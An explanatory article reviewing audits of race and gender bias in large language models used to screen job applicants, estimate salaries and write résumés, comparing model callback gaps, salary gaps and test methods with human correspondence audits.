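# Bias in large language models that judge people: audit findings and the limits of automated assessment

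## What does bias mean when a language model judges a person?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing. Developers build these models for general use, and people now use them for work that used to need a human assessor, such as screening job applicants, reviewing research papers or grading essays. In these qualitative judgement tasks, the model rates, ranks, selects or describes a person or their work, and there is no agreed correct answer, such as the score an applicant should have received, to check its output against.

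A claim that a model is biased when it judges people must therefore be based on a comparison between people, or between two versions of the same person. Several such comparisons are possible, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### How a prompt makes a judge

Older screening software learned to predict the scores that human raters had given an employer's past applications. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that a general language model can work without such examples, because a high-level description of the task is enough. This makes the model more like a human evaluator with an intuitive sense of what experience is worth, and it makes distorted answers harder to predict.

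The description goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A judging prompt usually sets a role, gives some criteria, includes the document and specifies the response format, the fixed form that the answer must take: a score, a yes or no, a ranking or a written assessment.

Gaebler and colleagues built such a prompt for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, using the files of 801 real applicants. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and transcript of recorded interview answers. The prompt asked the model to summarize the candidate's qualifications in prose, then score experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5 and give an overall hiring recommendation on the same scale. Someone must then choose a cut-off to decide who goes forward. With a cut-off of 4, everyone who scores 4 or 5 does.

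Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a much barer prompt. They told the model to act as a human-resources hiring manager, gave it the firm, job title, location, posting date and one candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone screen. The prompt contained no criteria, so the model had to supply its own idea of a good candidate.

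One résumé from a third audit shows how much the measurement of bias depends on the form of the model's answer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made several versions of an HR administrator's résumé. One describes Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) as an "understanding" professional and "people manager". Another describes Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Past jobs, schooling and skills are identical in both. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of a recruiter, read each version and produced a salary estimate, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short written recommendation.

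The researchers did the same with 2,484 résumés. On average, the model estimated a salary $899 higher for the male version. The top five job suggestions for the two versions had only two or three titles in common, roughly, but the lists tilted only slightly towards management jobs for men. The recommendations used more words for warmth and fewer for agency (being decisive or assertive) when describing the female versions. An auditor who had collected only the job lists would have judged the model less biased than one who had collected only the salaries.

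### Three things that people call bias

Bias can mean that a model gives different verdicts on two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The name is a demographic cue, which is anything in a document that signals a person's race, gender or membership in another group. Pronouns, a college or a dialect can also be demographic cues.

Another meaning is unequal selection rates: among the people who actually applied, members of one group get through more often than members of another. Two measures describe this. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' rates of advancing to the next stage, in percentage points:

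callback gap = (selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B) × 100

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer advances 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, the callback gap is 10 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. If the employer instead advances 5 of 100 from group A and 4 of 100 from group B, the ratio is still 0.8, but the gap is only 1 percentage point.

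US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on few applicants. A stricter test also requires statistical significance, which matters when samples are small. With only 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it almost never would.

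The third meaning is stereotyped description. A model may call one candidate supportive and another decisive on the strength of the same record.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a job requires a licence, and 50 of the 100 applicants in group A hold one, compared with 40 of the 100 in group B. A model that advances every licence holder and nobody else produces the 10-point gap and the 0.8 ratio above, yet swapping the names on any application would not change the model's decision. Whether the outcome is fair depends on whether the job really needs the licence, which can't be determined from the selection rates.

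Suppose a model screens 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which is typically white in one copy and typically Black in the other. In 30 pairs only the white-named copy advances, and in another 30 only the Black-named copy does. Both groups have the same selection rate, although the name decided the outcome in 60 pairs. Selection rates can also be equal when a model consistently penalizes one group, if that group is better qualified.

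Equal scores and selection rates don't rule out stereotyped descriptions, because they don't measure wording. Those descriptions may matter to whoever reads the recommendation next. Keita and colleagues found differences in wording, but these mostly followed adjectives that the researchers had written into the two versions of the document. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely produced a significant difference, so the models were largely repeating the document's own language.

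The Texas applications show why selection rates alone are hard to interpret. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only candidates with a score of 5 as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants had the higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, but even precise ones would not have shown whether the model favoured some groups or the groups differed in their qualifications. The researchers ran an experiment to separate these two explanations.

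### The correspondence audit

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue such as a name, and compare the decisions. Social scientists have used the method on human decision-makers for at least fifty years. Employment statistics leave out much of what an employer sees, so a gap between groups might reflect something the researcher cannot observe. Audit researchers rule out that explanation by assigning names to résumés at random.

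An older alternative was to send matched pairs of actors to real interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), describe three problems with this method that paper applicants avoid: no two people match in everything an interviewer might notice, the actors know the purpose of the study and may change their behavior to suit it, and the cost keeps samples small.

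Their own experiment became the template. In 2001 and 2002, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent four résumés per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in a Chicago street survey did not associate with the expected race.

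Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a callback gap of 3.2 points and, by the formula above, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a rise that chance could easily explain. Most employers had no opportunity to show a preference, since 83% of the advertisements led to no callback for anyone. Employers favoured the white applicants in 8.4% of cases and the Black applicants in 3.5%.

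Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their study. It measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. A name only suggests race, some employers may not notice it, and many Black Americans do not have a racially distinctive name. The study also used only newspaper advertisements, which are one of several ways to find work.

Eighteen years later, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to four pairs of applications per job, each pairing a Black name with a white one. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is about 0.92, so a check against the four-fifths (0.8) threshold alone would find nothing wrong, even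 though a difference of this size in a sample this large is practically impossible by chance.

The average also hides large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could identify 23 discriminating companies with high confidence. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but it varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points because some favoured men and others favoured women. Some real employers therefore treated men and women differently, even though there was almost no overall difference in rates.

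### Is the human baseline 2.1 points or 1.6?

Later papers quote two figures for this experiment. Keita and colleagues give 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give 1.6, which they describe as the gap after conditioning on employer-by-occupation fixed effects, that is, comparing only applications for the same kind of work at the same employer.

The original paper by Kline and colleagues supports an average gap of 2.1 points. This is the estimated effect of a Black name on the chance of contact, adjusted for region, timing and the other traits they varied. The main text does not report the average gap of 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues describe. The closest analysis, which separates the influence of companies from that of job titles, lists a mean gap of 2.0 points. A much lower figure is unlikely because Kline and colleagues sent each job applications with Black and white names in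 pairs, so comparing within employers should barely change the average.

The original contains numbers close to 1.6, but they measure other quantities. One is the estimated standard deviation of the racial gap across companies, obtained by comparing waves of the experiment. Another is the average company gap under an alternative model in the appendix, where the model allows some companies to favour Black applicants. A regression table also shows a difference of 1.6 points, but only for a baseline group of younger men.

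So 2.1 points is the figure to compare a language model with. The choice matters because a model with a gap of 2.1 points is level with large American employers by this figure but looks worse than them by the other.

### What changes when the employer is a model

To audit a language model, a researcher puts the paired applications into prompts and collects the answers. The applications don't have to fool a recruiter, and testing thousands of pairs costs little. The researcher can submit the two copies in separate requests, so the second answer cannot depend on the first. Gao and colleagues also turned off the randomness in how a model picks its words so that it wouldn't add noise to the comparison.

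Researchers can check whether a model detected the cue. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked the models to state the applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. In the study by Keita and colleagues, models almost always recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions, but they recognised the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell.

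Results for models and human employers are less comparable than the shared method suggests. The 2.1-point figure is an average over 108 companies with very different hiring practices. Many companies might use the same model, so any bias it has would repeat across all of them.

A correspondence audit also tests only the cue it changes. If an employer deletes every name beforehand, the model passes a name-swapping test automatically, even if it marks applicants down for a college or a career break that is common in one group. Such features are proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute without being one.

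### Where bias can enter

Bias can first enter a language model during pretraining, when the model learns from a huge collection of text. That text associates names and pronouns with occupations and traits, and the model can learn these associations along with grammar.

Developers then train the model further, largely on human preferences about which answers are better. Gaebler and colleagues consider this stage essential for preventing openly discriminatory output, but warn that it can leave traces of bias that are hard to foresee. Gao and colleagues suspect that it may even have reversed a bias, since the one 2023 model they tested leaned the opposite way from several later ones. However, they relied on the models' answers and did not compare any model before and after the extra training.

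The prompt is a third way bias can enter. In the salary experiment, changing the assigned role from regular recruiter to senior HR expert widened the gender gap in some models and narrowed it in others. But the pattern of results stayed much the same when Gaebler and colleagues rephrased their prompt for GPT-3.5, and when they added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

Bias can also enter through the wording of a document. Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés, varied the identity details separately from the descriptive wording, and had four models estimate salaries, each as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role and one of the four in the expert role. Replacing words typical of descriptions of women with words typical of descriptions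 of men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the identity details had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording explained the rest. Real letters of recommendation tend to describe women as caring and men as forceful, so a model that attaches a higher salary to "decisive" than to "empathetic" could favour men without seeing a name.

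## Do current models favour one race or gender when they screen job applicants?

When researchers change only the name on an application, most recent models show a small average gap between groups or none. Where there is a gap, it more often favours women and Black applicants than men and white applicants. The first audits had less consistent results, partly because they tested different kinds of model on different tasks.

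### Three early audits

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an early experiment that selected résumés by their similarity to a job description instead of asking a model for a decision. It used three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Search systems use these lists to find documents that match a query. Here the query was a job description and the documents were résumés. The researchers put a name at the top of each of 554 résumés, measured how closely each one matched each of 571 job descriptions, and counted the closest 10% as selected. With three models and nine occupations, they could run 27 tests of whether one group's names appeared among the selected résumés more often than another's.

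*AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), a university's October announcement of a study, reports that the tools favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In comparisons between Black men and white men, they favoured the white men's names every time.

These percentages measure how often one group came out ahead in the tests, not by how much, so 85.1% can't be compared directly with a callback gap of two points. The researchers also chose names to mirror the US population, which made the white names about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. Part of the preference may therefore have been for familiar names, regardless of race.

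Gaebler and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the Texas teaching applications. When they swapped the names and pronouns, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. According to its supplemental material, the score differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest changes where only applicants with the top score are hired.

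The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They ran this test on GPT-3.5 to check whether the model favoured teachers who resembled the Texas district's racially diverse pupils. The pattern also held when they gave the model only the résumé, without the interview.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a third pattern when they had GPT-3.5 score résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The study used about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn experience, education, skills and names. The résumés were not matched pairs, but random assignment in a sample this large makes the groups equally qualified on average.

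This pattern almost disappears when applicants are compared only by race. Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men. These differences average to −0.07, the overall race gap that An and colleagues report, which was not significant at the 5% level. An audit that did not report results separately for men and women would have missed the penalty for Black men.

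The researchers later ran the test on four more models. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones.

### Fourteen models, one-word answers

Gao and colleagues copied the field experiment by Kline and colleagues as closely as they could, with models in place of employers. They drew about 6,000 real entry-level job postings from a similar mix of large companies and created four pairs of profiles for each posting. In each pair, one profile had a Black name and the other had a white name. Fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026, answered yes or no to every profile, giving 24,024 complete pairs per model.

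GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of them, said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. In the remaining 22,628 pairs it gave both profiles the same answer, so those pairs add nothing to the gap:

callback gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 × 100 = 510 ÷ 24,024 × 100 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such a lopsided split. It looks only at the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If the model had no consistent preference, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. Chance would typically move that number by about 19. The actual count for white names was 255 above it. The test turns this into a single number, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

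χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

The 1 is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. If the model had no real preference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 871 and 904, so the result is 0.58, well within the range of chance.

McNemar's test treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each posting, so Gao and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. This changed none of their main conclusions and gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

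The table shows the gaps for all fourteen models. A positive number means the model favoured white or male applicants, a negative number means it favoured Black or female applicants, and "ns" marks a gap that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, apparently by mistake, since Anthropic released it a year later.

| Model | Release | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
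|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
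| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

No model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, but the gaps for two of them, Gemini and Grok, were small and not significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once. The other seven clearly favoured Black applicants.

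The gender comparison used 48,048 pairs per model. Ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, though Gemma's tiny gap is not statistically significant after the correction either. Claude 3 Haiku accepted about 25% of all profiles, and its gap of 5.8 points means it accepted roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. Its impact ratio is about 0.79, just under the four-fifths line, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Under the stricter test described earlier, this is adverse impact against men, the only such case in the table.

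GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured in American companies, but it is smaller relative to the share of applicants who succeeded. The model accepted 91% of applicants, while the companies contacted about a quarter. Its impact ratio is therefore about 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the companies. The model's gap is clearer in its rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black names and 8% for white names.

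GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of profiles in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although both used the same prompt and names from the same sources. The change of names is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, since the model's measured gaps are below one point. Gao and colleagues do not explain it either, so these results call for caution.

### Did the direction reverse between generations?

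Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across model generations. Their evidence that newer models don't prefer white or male names is fairly strong, since it comes from thirteen models by several developers. The evidence that older models did prefer them comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo.

Other audits of models from the same period found different patterns. In the teaching study, GPT-3.5 favoured women and non-white applicants, as the other models generally did, including Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2 from 2023. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 penalized Black men but favoured women, and only the first of these findings fits the reversal story. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real résumés to seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, and asked whether to hire the candidate.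 Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to get a yes, though most of the models suggested lower pay for them. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten models and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry.

Part of the disagreement could come from different versions of the same product. Gao and colleagues date their GPT-3.5-turbo to May 2023, while the published teaching study used a version from January 2024. But studies of the same version can also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé-screening studies of the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

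The claim of a reversal on gender is weak, because most audits of older models already found a preference for women. A reversal on race is possible but unproven. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) offers some support for the milder claim that gender and race bias has shrunk in recent models, but it also found that bias based on educational background remained significant.

The table shows no steady trend after 2023 either. OpenAI's models move from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, which Gao and colleagues read as an overcorrection followed by a return to neutrality. GPT-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, fits that sequence, but the newest model in the table, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The two Llama models, released four months apart, differ by almost three points, but their large difference in size could matter more than their release dates.

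Gao and colleagues add that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and they suggest a single cause in training. The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and roughly zero if GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, has by far the largest gap in favour of women and no detectable gap on race.

The explanation is also untested. The published teaching study proposes the same hypothesis, that training intended to correct bias produced the preference for women and minorities. An and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest that the preference may come from the internet text that models learn from.

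Gao and colleagues used a one-word answer format and switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the step in which many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model's near-zero gaps might not hold for an employer who leaves reasoning on. Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes little difference. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, and the reasoning models leaned towards women about as much as the others. But those models are older than GPT-5.4-mini, and choosing between two people is a different task from approving one.

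The researchers created male and female versions for both races, but their published race results for the fourteen models combine men and women. A penalty for Black men could cancel out an advantage for Black women, as it nearly did in the scores from GPT-3.5. The absence of a race gap in GPT-5.4-mini does not rule out such opposite effects for men and women.

### What one or two points mean for 100,000 applicants

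Suppose 100,000 equally qualified people apply, half with distinctively white names and half with distinctively Black names. Each percentage point of difference in callback rates means 500 fewer people from one group advance. Given their callback gaps, GPT-3.5-turbo would advance about 1,060 fewer Black applicants than white applicants, while Llama-3.1-8B would advance about 1,500 fewer white applicants than Black applicants.

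A result of "no gap" is also consistent with a range of possible gaps. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 points in favour of white names. In the same pool of applicants, that means anywhere from 240 fewer white applicants to 105 fewer Black applicants. The audit was large enough to rule out a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's, but it could not show that the gap was exactly zero.

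A gap of a given number of percentage points matters more when few applicants advance. If a model advances 5% of applicants on average and one group has a two-point advantage, the rates are 6% and 4%. With 50,000 applicants in each group, 3,000 people from one group advance and 2,000 from the other, and the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.67. At an average rate of 91%, a two-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. Employers can't assume that a gap measured at one selection rate will hold at another, because it may change when the model becomes stricter.

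Small average differences in scores can also matter more than they seem to. In the study by An and colleagues, Black men's average score from GPT-3.5 was 0.3 points below white men's. Because the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, this gap probably reflects larger drops for some Black men rather than a third of a point for each. If every change were a five-point drop, about 6 in every 100 Black men would have received one. An applicant would lose the job only if the drop took them below the cut-off.

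With a cut-off score of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be selected than otherwise similar white men. Black women were 1.7 points more likely to be selected than those white men, and white women were 1.4 points more likely. If 25,000 of the 100,000 applicants were Black men, about 350 fewer of them would pass than if the model had scored them like white men.

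### Audits of newer models

Gao and colleagues mostly tested the smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Employers might well choose these to screen large numbers of applicants, but the results may not apply to the companies' most capable models.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models that anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. The models scored each résumé from 0 to 100, once in full and once with three required qualifications missing. The researchers then compared every pair of the ten groups.

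Roy and colleagues found 29 significant differences in Nemotron and none in the other three models. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. They caution that a model with no significant differences is not necessarily neutral. Still, GPT-OSS-120B showed no detectable race gap in either their scores or the yes-or-no answers that Gao and colleagues collected, and this agreement makes the result more convincing. In a separate test with Indian names, none of the four models showed a significant difference between surnames from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames.

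A model can also show no gap because it barely responds to anything in the résumé. To check for this, *Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026), an audit of three current models, first confirmed that the models could recognize real differences in candidate quality. It then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, a looser prompt and the "culture fit" language that real employers use. Race and gender effects stayed very small, although the one downloadable model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), likewise found no name effect that remained significant after correction in any of its 36 planned comparisons.

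*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found, by contrast, that some recent models still discriminate against women and non-white candidates. The study varied the wording of the job advertisement given to six downloadable models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Female candidates scored lower when the advertisement stressed assertive qualities, and non-white candidates scored lower when its wording subtly excluded minorities. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group. This result does not contradict the name audits, because a model might treat people differently when it reads such a label even if it shows no gap between names.

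### How model, cue and task change the answer

The table sets the main audits side by side.

| Audit | Models | Cue | Task | Who the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | First name | Match résumés to job descriptions | White and male names in most tests with a difference |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eleven, 2023–2024 | Name, title and pronouns | Score from 1 to 5 after a written summary | Women and non-white applicants, moderately |
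| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later four more | Name | Score from 0 to 100 | Women; white men over Black men in most models |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven older models | Name or pronouns | Hire: yes or no | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | Fourteen, 2023–2026 | First and last name | Phone screen: yes or no | White and male names in one model; Black and female names or nobody in the rest |
| Rozado | Twenty-two | Name | Choose one of two CVs | Women, in every model |
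| Roy and colleagues | Four recent downloadable models | First name | Score from 0 to 100 | Some groups over others in one model; no detectable difference in three |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Six downloadable models | Explicit label | Score candidates for differently worded advertisements | Men and white candidates under some wordings |

The clearest preference for white names appears in Wilson and Caliskan's tests of embedding models, which compare texts by similarity and do not answer questions. Their result is a good reason to test search tools that sort résumés by similarity, but it is weak evidence about chatbots that read a résumé and give a recommendation.

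The measured bias depends on the task, even when the models and CVs stay the same. When the models Rozado tested had to choose between a man and a woman, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time, women's average score was only negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. A forced choice can reveal even a slight preference because the model cannot rate two candidates equally. The 13.8-point difference between women's and men's shares is therefore not comparable with a callback gap from separate yes-or-no decisions.

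Averages across jobs can also hide differences. *FAIRE* (2025) found a racial gap in every model it covered, but the favoured group varied by model and profession. GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, especially in IT and business development, while Llama 3.3 70B marked them down most, especially in finance. The same Llama model showed no detectable gap between Black and white names in the yes-or-no audit, which did not include Asian names.

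Most of these prompts also contain little information about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details about the company could create gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

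## Where can bias remain when average scores are nearly equal?

A callback gap is the difference between groups in one kind of decision, averaged over many jobs and candidates. The same model may also suggest a salary or write the summary that a recruiter reads, and a callback audit measures neither. The average can also be near zero when gaps favour different groups in different jobs, or when changing the name changes individual decisions in no consistent direction.

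### Salary estimates

The $899 salary difference described earlier is one of ten that Keita and colleagues measured. They made twelve versions of each of their 2,484 résumés, with one male and one female applicant from each of six groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Five models read every version, both as a regular recruiter working under time pressure and as a senior HR expert trained in fairness.

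The male versions had the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions. It favoured the male versions in every racial group and persisted across 48 different ways of analysing the data, such as leaving out the highest salaries. EU pay transparency rules require a joint pay assessment when an employer cannot justify a gap of 5% or more. The gaps in the study are smaller, but they would not cancel out across a large workforce because they all favour the male versions.

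The male and female versions also differed in their descriptive wording. To separate its effect from that of the name details in the 300-résumé experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers added mixed versions: a man's name with the wording typical of women, and a woman's name with the wording typical of men. Write S(name, wording) for the average salary estimate, with *m* for male and *f* for female. The effect of the name details is the change from a female to a male name, averaged over the two kinds of wording:

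name effect = ½[S(m, f) − S(f, f)] + ½[S(m, m) − S(f, m)]

The effect of the wording is the change from female-typical to male-typical wording, averaged over the two kinds of name:

wording effect = ½[S(f, m) − S(f, f)] + ½[S(m, m) − S(m, f)]

Adding the two effects cancels out the mixed versions and leaves S(m, m) − S(f, f), the full gap between the original male and female versions. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average for the original female versions, and "ns" marks an effect the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

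| Model | Role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-typical wording | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (ns) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (ns) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45 (ns) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
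| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47 (ns) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole salary gap. Changing only the names did not detectably lower women's salary estimates, so this result does not conflict with the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, which also changed only the names and found that the same model slightly favoured women.

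DeepSeek models favoured men on pay but women in hiring. In the recruiter role, a male name raised DeepSeek's salary estimate by 1.47% with the wording held constant, while DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by about two percentage points when it decided whom to phone. The two audits may not have used the same version, but Gerszberg and colleagues found the same split between hiring and pay in older models. An employer who uses a model for both decisions can't assume that a good result on one applies to the other.

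Race differences in salary were less consistent. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. Asian versions of the résumé tended to receive the highest estimates, and white and Native American versions the lowest. Each group's résumé also ended with its own line about affiliations and, for some groups, a language, so a model may have been responding to those details rather than to race.

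The five models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and two small models from the Llama and Mistral families. All are old by the standards of late 2026, and OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 before the 300-résumé experiment. The study shows that a salary gap can exist alongside small callback gaps, but it doesn't show that current models have a salary gap.

### Opposite gaps in different jobs

Gaps that favour men in some jobs and women in others can cancel out in an average. *Automating Inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, found this when language models wrote résumés and then screened them.

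*Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers assigned the gender in each prompt at random. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time, so the models had written different résumés for men and women for the same job. Including more specific details about education and experience in the prompt reduced some of these differences.

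The average gap in screening scores was close to zero. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, describes how the gap varied by occupation. The models marked women down in occupations where women are a minority, and men down where men are. In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was about 2.7%. Where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

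If 1,000 women applied for jobs of that last kind, such as mechanic, about 48 fewer of them would get interviews than if they had been men. If 1,000 men faced an equally large penalty in nursing, the overall gap would be zero, but about 96 people would still have lost an interview because of their gender.

The average also depends on which jobs it includes. An experiment that weights every occupation equally may find no gap, while an employer who hires mostly engineers sees a gap against women. Carrasco Farré suggests that this is why earlier studies contradicted each other. The choice of jobs could explain part of the disagreement about gender, since two audits of the same model could reach opposite results by using different jobs. But it does not explain why models disagreed about the same applications in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

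Recommended pay still differed by an average of 1.6%, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. This gap is well below the real pay gap between men and women, but within the range that Keita and colleagues found with a different design.

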